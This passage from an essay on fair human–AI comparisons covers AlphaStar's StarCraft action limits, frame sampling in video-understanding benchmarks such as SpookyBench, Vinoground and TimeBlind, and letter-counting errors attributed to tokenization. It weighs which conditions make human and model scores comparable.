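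The team tested how the restrictions affected the agents' performance. Agents trained only to imitate people did worse with the camera against StarCraft's strongest built-in opponent, though Vinyals and colleagues don't describe the effect as large. Tightening the action limit further made agents significantly weaker and, more surprisingly, so did loosening it. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed to act faster focus more on refining their control of units and less on learning varied strategies. These were short training runs on one map with one race, so extra speed might still help a fully trained agent against people.

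The new AlphaStar played anonymously on StarCraft's European server against people who had agreed to take part. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players. This is stronger evidence than the January matches because it covers more opponents, four maps instead of one, and all three races, under limits approved by TLO, a professional player. TLO found the conditions "very fair" and AlphaStar's control precise but not superhuman. He was by then part of the team and an author of the paper, so his verdict is not independent. MaNa thought the new limits made for compelling games and said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

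Grandmaster level is also a lower bar than beating the best professionals. The *Nature* paper gives a formula for turning ratings into odds. The chance that a player rated r beats one rated s is roughly

P = Φ((r − s) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives one half when the ratings are equal. AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg. The same method put TLO at 6,334. That gives AlphaStar about a 46% chance of beating him with Protoss and 19% with Zerg, whereas its predecessor had won all five of their games. The limits may explain part of the drop, but in December TLO had not been playing his usual race, and the earlier agents had specialised in one map and one race.

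### How closely should the limits match a person?

Vinyals and colleagues say there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" for human–computer matches. Players and researchers have disagreed about what the limits are for and where to set them.

Some people want the machine to play exactly as a person does. A commenter in *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, a discussion on LessWrong, proposed giving it a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, which would stop it acting all over the map at once. A 2016 survey of AI researchers had specified an agent that receives only a video of the screen. This approach is attractive because nobody has to work out in advance which advantages matter. However, the commenter did not know whether a robot could also move a mouse with superhuman precision. If it could, designers would have to limit its precision to a human level and choose which players to use as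 the standard.

It is also unclear which human speed testers should make the program match. A professional who reaches 600 actions per minute by tapping keys may manage only 300 in a battle, partly because it takes time to see what is happening and choose a response. Testers can limit a program's actions exactly, but they cannot measure how fast a person's hands would be in a battle if the person did not have to think.

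Others would accept inexact limits, as long as they err on the strict side, so that a win must come from better decisions. Korzekwa's recordings suggest a starting point, since one professional won with a combat peak of about 215 APM. If AlphaStar could beat top players under that limit, without help from its view of the map or its precision, speed would be a poor explanation for its wins. Korzekwa cares about fairness because everyone already knows that computers are fast, and the interesting question is whether they can make better decisions.

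The main difficulty is separating speed from decision-making in StarCraft. Each command is a decision, and professionals outpace amateurs largely because they know sooner what to do. A program that finds good moves faster than a professional is therefore better in much the same way that the professional is better than an amateur. Testers can still strictly limit the program to no more commands than its opponent and see whether it wins. But if it loses, they won't know whether it made poor decisions or whether they set the limit too low.

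Another suggestion in the LessWrong discussion was to play at a tenth of the normal speed, like chess with a long time limit. People would then have time to consider each command, and the machine's quick reactions would matter less. By Choi's argument, though, this would be a different game. A win at that speed would be evidence of planning more than of skill at StarCraft as people play it.

A former semi-professional player went further and called the whole debate misguided. The player argued that StarCraft rewards fast thinking, so a machine that thinks faster is better at StarCraft, and that the January matches showed roughly what superhuman play looks like. This is reasonable if the question is who wins. But DeepMind had chosen the game partly because it seemed to require long-term planning with incomplete information, and had credited the wins to better decisions. Anyone using the matches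 to judge whether AI can plan needs to know how much planning contributed to the wins. Choi takes a similar view, treating fairness as a proxy for whether researchers are working on the right problems.

Korzekwa recommends paying less attention to direct comparisons and more to the broad course of progress. On this view, AlphaStar showed either that AI could plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or that winning at StarCraft required less of this than people had thought. The online games offer some support for the second possibility. Korzekwa estimated, from recordings that players had shared, that the agents won most of their games against Grandmasters. Yet they sometimes trapped themselves in their own bases with badly placed buildings and stuck with tactics that were plainly failing.

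## Video: people watch the film, models get sampled frames

AlphaStar received more of the game than its human opponents did, but with video, people usually receive more than the model. A person watches the whole film, while a model gets a limited number of stills that software takes from it at intervals (frame sampling). If the model answers a question wrongly, it may be bad at following events, or the relevant event may have happened between two stills.

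Sampling is the first of several steps that can remove information from a video. Software often shrinks the frames as well. A network called a vision encoder then turns them into tokens, which the language model receives with the question. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) notes that video models typically analyse each frame separately and only then combine the results over time.

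Models differ in how much of a video they process. In *Watch, Don't Glance*, Hanif, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on clips of at most ten seconds. Of the four they ran on their own computers, one received 16 frames per clip, one received 32, and two received two frames per second. The model that received 32 frames then compressed each group of four frames from 1,024 tokens to 64.

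### What sampling can destroy

Suppose a warning light flashes three times a second and is on for a third of each cycle. Software that samples one frame a second always catches the light at the same point in its cycle, so a minute of video gives sixty frames in which the light is either always on or always off. A light that flashes twice a second can produce the same sixty frames. Engineers call this aliasing. A longer recording doesn't help, but sampling ten times a second would catch every flash.

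The data processing inequality, introduced earlier, can be written in symbols. Let Y be the correct answer to a question about a film, X the film, Z the sampled frames and A the model's reply. The frames depend on the answer only through the film, and the reply depends on it only through the frames. Then

I(Y; A) ≤ I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I(Y; X) is the Shannon information that the film carries about the answer. To find how much sampling loses, split the film's information into two parts:

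I(Y; X) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; X | Z)

The last term is the information that sampling lost, which is what the film would add for someone who already had the frames. It cannot be negative. Suppose the question is whether the light flashes two or three times a second, and both are equally likely. The film supplies one bit and the sampled frames supply none, so no model can do better than a coin toss from those frames.

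Sampling frames does no harm if the question is what colour the light is and at least one sampled frame shows it on. Many video tests are closer to this case. Zhang, Cai and Lee (2024) point out in *Vinoground* that on several popular benchmarks, most models score about the same however many frames they receive, and one frame is often enough. To test whether models can follow events, researchers have therefore written questions that no single frame can answer, and sampling can hurt a model's performance most on these questions.

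### A shape hidden in moving noise

SpookyBench, the test that Upadhyay and colleagues built, is an extreme case. It consists of 451 short videos, each of which hides a word, an object or a moving scene in a field of black and white specks. To hide a word, the researchers fill the letters with one random pattern and the background with another. As the video plays, the letters stay where they are, but the pattern inside them slides in one direction and the pattern outside slides in the opposite direction. If N₁ and N₂ are the two patterns and v is the speed, the speck at position (x, y) in frame t is

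F_t(x, y) = N₁(x, y + vt) inside the letters

F_t(x, y) = N₂(x, y − vt) outside them

and each pattern starts again from the opposite edge when it runs out.

Pausing the video makes the word disappear, because the specks in a single frame are random, with the same odds of being white inside the letters as outside. If each speck is one pixel, a frame contains no information about the word. Two neighbouring frames can be enough in principle, because comparing them shows that the specks in one region moved up while the rest moved down. People pick out that region without effort because they automatically group things that move together, a tendency psychologists call common fate. In the moving scenes, the specks instead slide across the nearer parts of the scene and stay still elsewhere.

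Six people watched all the videos and typed what they saw. They were right 98.0% of the time (98.9% on words, 98.2% on objects and 94.3% on moving scenes). Upadhyay and colleagues list results for 29 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every one scored 0%. Telling the models to work step by step did not help, and neither did more lenient grading. Models in the Qwen series tended to answer "clock" or "coffee cup" whatever the video contained.

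### Changing the frame rate for each side

People scored 98% on SpookyBench and models scored 0%. But if a model received one frame a second, its failure might only show that the task is impossible at that rate, not that the model lacks an ability. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore reduced the frame rate for both sides. Three people watched 120 of the videos at five frame rates, and four models (GPT-4o and three Qwen models) received videos with the frame rate reduced in the same way.

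| Frames per second | People | Models | Share of the original gap that disappears if people watch at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 0% | 87% |
| 10 | 59.4% | 0% | 38% |
| 20 | 95.0% | 0% | 1% |
| 30 | 95.6% | 0% | 0% |

Write H(r) for the human score at r frames a second and M(r) for the model score. Suppose that people would normally watch at 30 frames a second and that models would normally receive one. The gap between them is H(30) − M(1) = 95.6 points. There are two ways to work out how much of it comes from sampling. One is to give people the model's frame rate:

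H(30) − M(1) = [H(30) − H(1)] + [H(1) − M(1)] = 95.6 + 0

The other is to give the models the human frame rate:

H(30) − M(1) = [M(30) − M(1)] + [H(30) − M(30)] = 0 + 95.6

In each line, the first bracket is the part of the gap that changing the frame rate removes, and the second is the part that remains. Showing people one frame a second removes the whole gap, but giving the models 30 removes none of it. A researcher who ran only the human condition could report that people and models perform equally well on equal input, while one who ran only the model condition could report that sampling has nothing to do with the gap.

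The two calculations agree only when the extra frames help people and the model equally, so that H(30) − H(1) = M(30) − M(1). There is no reason to expect this in general, so a fair test has to include both conditions. Averaging the two answers would attribute half of the gap to sampling, which is not what either experiment found.

Both results make sense if the models face two obstacles. People fail at one frame a second, so too few frames are enough to cause failure. The models still fail at 30 frames a second, which suggests that they would fail for some other reason as well. Fixing the frame rate alone would then not be enough, even though the models need the extra frames. The tie at one frame a second is little evidence about ability, because a test on which everybody scores zero cannot separate good viewers from bad ones.

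The tie also doesn't prove that the answer was missing from the frames. A program could probably still find regions that had moved in opposite directions by sliding one still over another taken a second later until the specks lined up. People can't do this by eye when the specks have jumped too far. The slow videos therefore probably keep much of their Shannon information but lose nearly all of their usable information for a human viewer. By contrast, no program could recover the answer in the flashing light example.

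### Did 30 frames a second reach the models?

Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the frame rate does not explain the gap and that the models' design prevents them from extracting meaning from motion. This conclusion depends on the models having received every frame of the 30-frame videos. The researchers changed the videos' frame rate but do not report how many frames each model's own software kept.

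Frame sampling could greatly affect SpookyBench results. The clips average 7.1 seconds, or 213 frames at 30 frames per second. If the software kept 32 of those frames, the model would get about 4.5 per second, and people scored only 12.8% at 5 per second. M(30) = 0 is therefore a result for files with 30 frames per second, but the rate inside the model may have been much lower. Shrinking the 960-by-540-pixel frames would also blend neighbouring specks into grey, because the specks are only one to three pixels wide.

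In a further experiment, the researchers trained two vision networks to say whether a video contained anything hidden. Each network received 64 frames per clip, and both scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Sixty-four frames should be plenty if they are close together in time, but each frame was only 256 by 256 pixels, about an eighth of the original area. If the researchers shrank whole frames to that size, they probably removed much of the pattern the networks were supposed to follow. Upadhyay and colleagues also trained two video models on as many as 1,100 clips, and both still scored 0% on new ones. Too little training is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't show whether the frames were the problem.

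The models did improve when the researchers used an older computer-vision method to find where the direction of motion changed and drew those boundaries onto the noisy frames. GPT-4o then scored 59.1% and Qwen2-VL-7B 51.5%. Both did better on objects than on words, and still got almost none of the moving scenes right.

The result confirms that the full videos contain the information and that the models can recognise many of the shapes once they are outlined. Upadhyay and colleagues take it as evidence that the models lack a way to compare frames. This is plausible, but each outline comes from comparing neighbouring frames, so a single still both spares the model that comparison and includes information from frames the model may never have received. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models lacked the frames or could not compare them. A better check would be to send a model a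 short run of consecutive frames at full size and record how many arrived.

### Thirty-two frames for both sides

SpookyBench is unusual in needing so many frames. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary events in Vinoground, which has 500 pairs of short captioned videos. The two captions in each pair use the same words in a different order, for example "the man eats then watches TV" and "the man watches TV then eats". In the caption task, a test taker sees one video and chooses between the two captions. A pair counts as correct only if both videos are matched to the right caption, so guessing would get 25% of pairs right.

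Some people took the test with the full clips, and others with silent ten-second videos made from 32 frames of each clip. On the caption task, people scored 93.4% with the full clips and 91.4% with the 32 frames. GPT-4o, the best model tested, scored 54.0% with 32 frames, or 59.2% when told to reason step by step.

Vinoground's 32-frame videos ran at about three frames a second, which lowered people's scores by two points. In SpookyBench, even five frames a second lowered them by 83 points. The harm from sampling depends on the question as well as the rate. Three frames a second are usually enough to tell whether a man ate before or after he watched television, but far too few to follow specks that look alike.

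The full clips also had sound, so the two-point drop may not come from the frames alone. Each human answer is the most common reply from ten people, so the human score describes a panel, and an average participant might do worse. If ten people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, more than half of them will be right on about 97% of questions.

Vinoground also has a task in which the test taker chooses between two videos for one caption. People scored 94.0% with the full clips and 90.8% with 32 frames, while GPT-4o scored 38.2%, or 51.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The inputs were less equal in this task because Zhang and colleagues joined the two videos into one before sampling frames for the models. A model with 32 frames therefore had only about 15 from each video, while people in the 32-frame condition had 32 from each.

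Giving the models more frames helped only up to a point. The caption score of LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open-weight model, rose from 33.4% with two frames to 48.4% with 32, then fell to 46.2% with 64. GPT-4o fell from 54.0% with 32 frames to 49.0% with 64. Sampling is a poor explanation for the gap between people and models, since it stayed large both when people saw the same number of frames as the models and when the models got more. The evidence for this conclusion is stronger than what SpookyBench alone provides, although nobody gave the models the full clips.

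### More frames, but only for the models

*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a similar idea. Each of its 600 items has two videos that look almost the same in any still but differ in timing or movement. For example, a person shakes a cup in one video and holds it still in the other. Each pair comes with two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the videos. A test taker must answer both questions correctly for both videos to get credit for the item, so guessing would succeed one time in sixteen.

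People got 98.2% of the items right, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, got 48.2% when given one frame per second. The researchers then gave four models more frames.

| Model | 1 frame a second | 5 frames a second | 10 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48.2% | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 46.3% | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 31.2% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 25.8% | 35.0% | 26.5% |

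All four models did best at five frames a second and did worse at ten. They had at least as much information at ten, since that sample can include every frame from the sample at five, but they used it less well. An ideal viewer could ignore the extra frames. Zhang and colleagues, who saw the same pattern in Vinoground, suspect that models are bad at discarding repeated material.

Li and colleagues list the human score of 98.2% beside all three frame rates, but they describe only one human evaluation, so people apparently never saw the sparse versions. Nobody knows how many of the 600 items people could still solve from eight or nine stills, which can miss the detail that matters. For example, one pair of videos differs in whether a person picks up a book and a cup together or picks up the cup after a short delay. If the delay lasts half a second, a model given one frame per second has only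 an even chance of getting a frame from it.

The scores for different kinds of question suggest that sampling is not the main problem. At one frame a second, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 69.4% of the questions about whether events overlap, meet or follow one another, where a brief moment can decide the answer, but only 24.3% of those about the direction of movement. A person who walks from left to right over several seconds should still be further right in the later frames, so sampling probably didn't hide most of those answers. GPT-5's overall score fell to 3.0% when the researchers shuffled its frames, so it was using their order to some extent.

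The same calculation can be done for all three tests, where the results exist. The figures below are in percentage points. The gap is between people who saw the full video and a model that saw sampled frames (GPT-4o for Vinoground, Gemini 3 Pro for TimeBlind).

| Test | Gap | Removed by giving people sampled frames | Removed by giving models more frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpookyBench | 95.6 | 95.6 (1 a second) | 0 (30 a second) |
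| Vinoground, caption task | 39.4 | 2.0 (32 frames) | −5.0 (64 frames) |
| TimeBlind | 50.0 | no result | 8.0 (5 a second) |

The minus sign means the extra frames widened the gap. In TimeBlind, extra frames account for 16% of the gap at five frames per second and 3% at ten, so the choice of frame rate can change the result even when only one side's input changes.

### A study that declined to compare

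In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on the same tasks but declined to conclude which was better, because a person who answers a series of questions remembers the earlier ones and may learn from them, while a model starts afresh with each question. They consider the design of sound comparisons an open problem and use their ten human participants' scores only to show that the tasks are solvable.

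In one task, the test taker watches a video and chooses which of four short sequences of frames came just before or after a given action. One wrong option is the correct sequence played backwards. People got 44% right and the best model, Kimi-K2.6, got 33.5%, where chance is 25%. When asked to predict how a tower of blocks would move, people scored 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.6%.

Their caution is reasonable, but the problem they describe can be reduced. Li and colleagues divided the four combinations in each TimeBlind item among four people, so nobody could answer one by remembering another. Participants could still get better at this type of question with practice. Testers could measure that by comparing people's early and late answers, or let the model see its earlier questions too. Refusing to compare human and model scores also has limited effect when they appear in the same table,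 as they do in this paper, because readers will compare them anyway.

Chakraborty and colleagues also found that the form of the answers mattered. On the before-or-after task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.9% when the options were written descriptions and about 30% when they were frames. A benchmark with written options would have made the model look much better at following a video. But on the tower of blocks, Gemini's score fell from 69.6% to 45.1% when the researchers replaced the frames with captions written by another model, apparently because the captions left out details it needed.

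### Newer models and tests

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, ran two later models on TimeBlind with 32 frames per video. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45.5% and GPT-5.1 scored 27.0%. Neither is its maker's newest model. Li and colleagues had reported 48.3% for GPT-5, also with 32 frames. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to be that much worse at following events than the model it replaced. The two groups used different software and perhaps different settings, so the 21-point drop is a reason to be cautious about comparing scores across papers.

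A second test, DyBench, uses pairs of videos that Du and colleagues made by reversing, mirroring or reordering footage. A model must answer correctly for both videos in a pair. Du and colleagues report scores of 71.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44.9% for GPT-5.1.

Their main experiment gives better evidence about what sampled frames contain. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on pairs of original and altered videos and rewarded it for changing its answer when the alteration mattered. Its TimeBlind score rose from 27.8% to 36.0%, while the number of frames stayed at 32. Ordinary training on the same material raised it to only 30.5%. The frames therefore held information that the model had not been using, so sampling did not cause all of its original errors.

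Hanif and colleagues built a larger test, GRIP-V, from computer-generated clips of gears, liquids, hidden objects and similar scenes. People answered 91.2% of 7,720 questions correctly, and the best of the eleven models, Qwen3.6-27B, answered 61.1% of the same questions correctly. All eleven models have openly available weights, so the test didn't include the strongest commercial systems. The models had to reply with a single letter, with extended reasoning turned off where possible.

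The human score also needs some caution. It comes from three people, who reportedly took a median of 8.9 seconds per clip. The clips average 7.7 seconds and have ten questions each, so 8.9 seconds seems too short to watch a clip and answer its questions. The figure may be the time per question.

Hanif and colleagues showed people the video itself and did not test them on sampled frames. They also tested three of the models on 16 frames per clip. The models' scores stayed within 1.4 points of those on the normal video input, so more frames would probably have added little. Shuffling the 16 frames lowered the scores of two of these models by about ten points, so the order of the frames mattered for those two.

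The results by question type are also evidence against sampling as the cause of the gap. People scored above 84% at every level of difficulty. The best model score fell from 81.7% on simple observation to 45.0% on questions about what would have happened if something in the scene had been different, such as the driving gear turning the other way. No frame shows the answer to such a question, so a test taker has to work it out from what did happen.

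## Counting letters: people see characters, models see tokens

Splitting text into tokens doesn't remove any letters, whereas sampling frames from a film can remove the event that a question asks about. Yet "How many r's are in strawberry?" became the best-known example of an easy question that language models got wrong. The usual explanation is that models receive tokens rather than letters. This only partly explains the errors, because models that all receive tokens range from very poor to perfect on questions like this one.

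### Adding up the tokens

GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", which contain one, zero and two r's. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that the word in capitals becomes "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY", which contain zero, one, zero and two, so the total is still three. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) contains a short proof that adding the counts for each token always gives the correct total.

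Let z₁ to zₙ be the tokens of a word, s(z) the text that token z stands for, and #ₐ(x) the number of times the letter a occurs in a text x. Joining the tokens' texts in order gives back the word:

word = s(z₁) s(z₂) … s(zₙ)

Each occurrence of the letter lies in exactly one of these pieces, so adding up the pieces counts every occurrence once:

#ₐ(word) = #ₐ(s(z₁)) + #ₐ(s(z₂)) + … + #ₐ(s(zₙ))

A model can count the r's in a word if it has learned how many each token contains, even if it doesn't know where in the token they are. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, so a table covering all 26 letters would have about 2.6 million entries, most of them zero. Tokenization counts as recoding rather than information loss because such a table can recover the letter counts from the tokens.

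Adding up the counts from each token works only for single letters. The pair "ra" occurs once in "strawberry", across the boundary between "str" and "aw", so none of the three tokens contains it. To find it, a model would need information about the first and last letters of each token.

Boman's proof shows that a model could answer, but not that any trained model has learned to. A model has to learn a word's spelling many times over, because variants of the word can have entirely different tokens. Rabe and colleagues list 16 ways of writing "strawberry" that differ only in capitals or in the character before the word, which together use 22 different tokens.

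To test whether knowing the spellings helps, they also trained pairs of small models on identical text, and in one model of each pair they added each token's spelling to the numbers that represent the token. In the largest pair, accuracy at counting letters was 12.6% without the spellings and 27.4% with them. Missing spellings were part of the problem, but the model that had them still got nearly three-quarters of the questions wrong.

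Training can also make a model better at using ordinary tokens. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked GPT-4o how many r's there were in each of 7,790 English words, and it got 15.25% of them wrong. After they had trained it further on a different set of words with the correct answers, it got 0.74% of the original words wrong. The tokens were the same before and after, so the information had been there all along. The training on r's also cut the errors on m's from 11.8% to 1.6%, though it hardly helped with a's. (Conde and colleagues print the tokens of "strawberry" as "str", "raw" and "berry". By the sum above, that word has four r's.)

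### Do tokens cause the mistakes?

*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) asks four kinds of question about 175,000 strings of four to ten characters taken from a large collection of text. The seven models tested had to reply with only a number.

| Question | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How many times does this letter occur? | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48.0% | 65.5% |
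| Where does this letter first occur? | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Where does it last occur? | 32.4% | 63.1% |
| All questions | 50.3% | 70.7% |

The strawberry question belongs to the easiest kind. Uzan and Pinter then checked which features of a word were correlated with wrong answers. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and −1 means that accuracy always falls as the feature increases. For counting one letter, the average correlation was −0.31 with the number of times the letter occurs, −0.21 with the length of the word and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. Models tended to do worse when the letter occurred more often or the word was longer, but the number of tokens made little difference.

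On questions about position, by contrast, GPT-4o did worse the longer the token containing the letter. No other feature that Uzan and Pinter examined was more strongly related to its accuracy on these questions.

The weak correlation for counting doesn't rule out tokenization as a cause of errors, though. The correlation reflects only differences between words, and every word in CharBench reached the models as tokens. If tokenization made all words harder by the same amount, the correlation would be zero.

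To measure a handicap that all the words share, researchers have to remove it. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs*, asked GPT-4o-mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. They wrote some strings normally and punctuated others so that each letter got its own token. These are the results for strings of 10 to 20 letters:

| | Ordinary string | One letter per token |
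|---|---|---|
| Model answers at once | 30.1% | 50.7% |
| Model reasons step by step | 45.7% | 96.8% |

Separating the letters alone added 21 points and reasoning alone added 16, but together they added 67. A researcher who tried only one of the changes would have thought it fairly unimportant. The punctuation changes the text as well as the tokens, and a string like "abaab" is not a word, so the size of the effect may not carry over to "strawberry". But these numbers are hard to explain if tokens make no difference.

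*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) also reports a token effect in eight open-weight models. It asked the models how many letters a word has in total. Without reasoning, they were right about 97.7% of English words that form a single token and 46.2% of those that take six or more.

That comparison is weaker than it looks because words that take six tokens are mostly long, and Larni and colleagues do not appear to have compared words of equal length. If hidden letters are the problem, it is also odd that one-token words were the easiest, since all of their letters are hidden.

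Their comparison of English words with random strings is more convincing, since the words and strings had the same lengths in most of the tasks. Tokenizers have few ready-made pieces for random strings, so these had about 1.9 letters per token, compared with 3.2 for English words. Of 197 comparisons across models and tasks, 25 showed a clear difference, and in 23 of those the random strings were easier. Shorter tokens seem to help, but only in a minority of cases.

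### When counting itself goes wrong

Counting the items in a list doesn't require knowing how they are spelled, so it tests counting separately from spelling. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on lists of three to fifteen items (*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, September 2026). The models still made many strange mistakes. Qwen 2.5-32B counted every list correctly in one set of ten-item lists but only 5% of the matching eleven-item lists, because it tended to answer with a nearby even number.

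All seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, by 7 to 24 points, even though the random strings took about four times as many tokens per item. If more tokens made counting harder, the models should have done worst on the random strings. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

Models that answered wrongly often still had the correct count in their internal activity. Ait Hou and colleagues used probes, which are simple programs trained to extract a particular fact from that activity. On lists that a model had miscounted, their probe recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues found something similar for letters in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026). Their small models did about as well as guessing between one, two and three, while probes recovered the right number from the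 activity at the word's last token more than 80% of the time. The last layers then lowered the probability of the right answer in favour of a default such as "1". A probe can find information that the model itself cannot use, so these results don't show that the models knew the answer.

Work on counting in long texts suggests why errors might follow the number of occurrences. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) borrows a formula from research on the human sense of number. Suppose a model that answers without reasoning has only a noisy impression of the count, and the noise grows in proportion to the count N. If the spread of the noise is σ when N is 1, the chance that the impression rounds to the right number is

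P(correct) = 2Φ(1 / (2Nσ)) − 1

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.15, the model is right 99.9% of the time when there is one occurrence, 73% when there are three and 50% when there are five. The formula takes no account of tokens, but it produces the kind of pattern that Uzan and Pinter found.

These findings can all be true because answering the strawberry question takes three steps. A model has to recover the letters from the tokens, count the r's and report the total. Conde's extra training and Zhang's separated letters made the first step easier, and accuracy went up. Counting the items in a list takes only the last two steps, and models fail at that too. The first step also matters more for some questions than others, since counting r's requires less exact information about a token than giving its length or a letter's position. A word split into more tokens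 isn't necessarily harder if the model has learned those tokens well, which would explain why the number of tokens made so little difference in CharBench.

### What would a matched test for people look like?

Uzan and Pinter call such questions trivially easy for people but give no human score. People would probably score close to 100% on short words if they could see the word and take a moment over it. CharBench did not show its models the individual letters or let them work through the question before answering.

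Token numbers would mean nothing to people, so a closer match is to name a Chinese character aloud and ask a literate person how many strokes it has. Someone who hears "mǎ, the word for horse" knows which character it is, but the sound doesn't reveal how many strokes it has. The listener has to already know that the traditional form has ten and the simplified form three, or work it out by recalling the character. A model that receives "berry" as token 15717 is in much the same position when asked to count the word's two r's.

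The comparison fails in several ways. The listener learned the character by writing it stroke by stroke, often hundreds of times, while a model mostly processes a token as a whole and learns its spelling from scattered evidence. People also rarely receive questions about writing by ear, whereas a model receives text only as tokens. If people scored poorly on the spoken test, the model's mistakes would seem less strange, but people would still score just as well when reading.

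The largest difference is that most listeners would trace the character on their palm and count as they went before answering. To match a model that must reply with only a number, testers would have to forbid this and demand an immediate answer. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman treated counting a letter's occurrences as a standard example of slow, effortful thinking. Even readers might therefore do worse than expected if they had to answer immediately.

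A proper experiment would therefore test people under four conditions, in which they either see the word or only hear it, and either answer at once or are free to write first. Zhang and colleagues ran the corresponding four conditions on a model. None of the letter-counting studies described here ran them on people, so these results don't show how much of the gap comes from tokens and how much from having to answer at once.

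### How models did in 2026

Halimeh and colleagues mainly studied how AI shopping agents respond to nudges, but they first had the models count letters to check what the reasoning setting did. They tested six models from 2025 and 2026, without tools, on five questions. One used the word "raspberry", and three used invented words such as "waspbewwy", which a model cannot have memorised. The fifth asked for the number of w's in "raspberry", which every model answered correctly every time. Each model answered each question 100 times with reasoning off and 100 times with it set to high.

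| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning high | Spelled the word out in its answer, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.8% | 100% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.6% | 96.0% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.0% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These models almost solved the task when they could reason first. Without reasoning, their accuracy depended less on model size than on whether they wrote the letters out. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller of the two Claude models, spelled out the word in every answer and was always right. GPT-5.4 usually replied with one short sentence. It miscounted the w's in "waspbewwy" all 100 times without reasoning and counted them correctly all 100 times with it.

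Turning reasoning off therefore doesn't create the same condition for every model. The Claude models still worked through the problem in their visible replies. An instruction to answer only with a number, like CharBench's, would have prevented that and might well have lowered their scores. The five questions are also a small sample, however often the researchers repeated them. GPT-5.4 got "laspbelly" right 99 times out of 100 without reasoning, so its failure on "waspbewwy" is hardly typical of invented words.

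Reasoning does not help with every question about letters. When shown four worked examples in SyntaxBench, Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes less accurately with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (95.2%).

Widely used AI products were still miscounting letters in 2026. On 28 April, the official ChatGPT account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple ‘how many “r”s* (2026), one user then got it to answer that "cranberry", which has three r's, has one, and GPT-5.5 gave the journalist an answer of two. In June, *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reported that Google's AI search summaries still counted p's in "Google".

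These are single conversations, so they don't give an error rate, but they suggest that the strawberry question is now nearly worthless as a test, since developers know it and the right answer is widely available online. In *How many r are in strawberry*, a trial by the software company Opper, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered three. The makers of these models have since released newer ones, and a fair test of the newer models would need words that nobody has asked about before.

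A model that can run code can count letters more easily. Uzan and Pinter note that the question translates into one short Python command. The command gives the exact answer for text of any length, so the model can fail only by writing the wrong command or not using one.

### An odd alphabet or a missing habit

Some people think the mistakes show only that models read text in unusual units. In the discussion of *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, one commenter points out that a model sees the single letter "e" often enough to know what it is, but rarely sees text stating that an opaque token contains one. On this view, laughing at the model is like laughing at the listener who doesn't know how many strokes a character has. The large improvement that Conde and colleagues got from a few thousand examples supports this view, because a deep flaw in reasoning should have been harder to repair.

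Yank-Jacobs doubts the tokenization explanation because "strawberry" is so common that its tokens must be familiar to any model. But a model can be familiar with a token without having learned its spelling, just as people use words fluently for years before they learn to write them.

The opposing view is that miscounting letters can reveal a real flaw, because most current models can spell. GPT-5.4 could write out "waspbewwy" and count correctly when it had room to reason. Without that room, it confidently gave a wrong answer, whereas Claude spelled the word out in its reply under the same setting. A person who isn't sure of a number counts again or says so. A model that has a reliable method but doesn't use it has a flaw that also matters in other tasks, such as adding up an invoice.

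I think the second view better fits the chatbot that miscounts the letters in "cranberry", while the first better fits a model that has to answer immediately with only a number.

 

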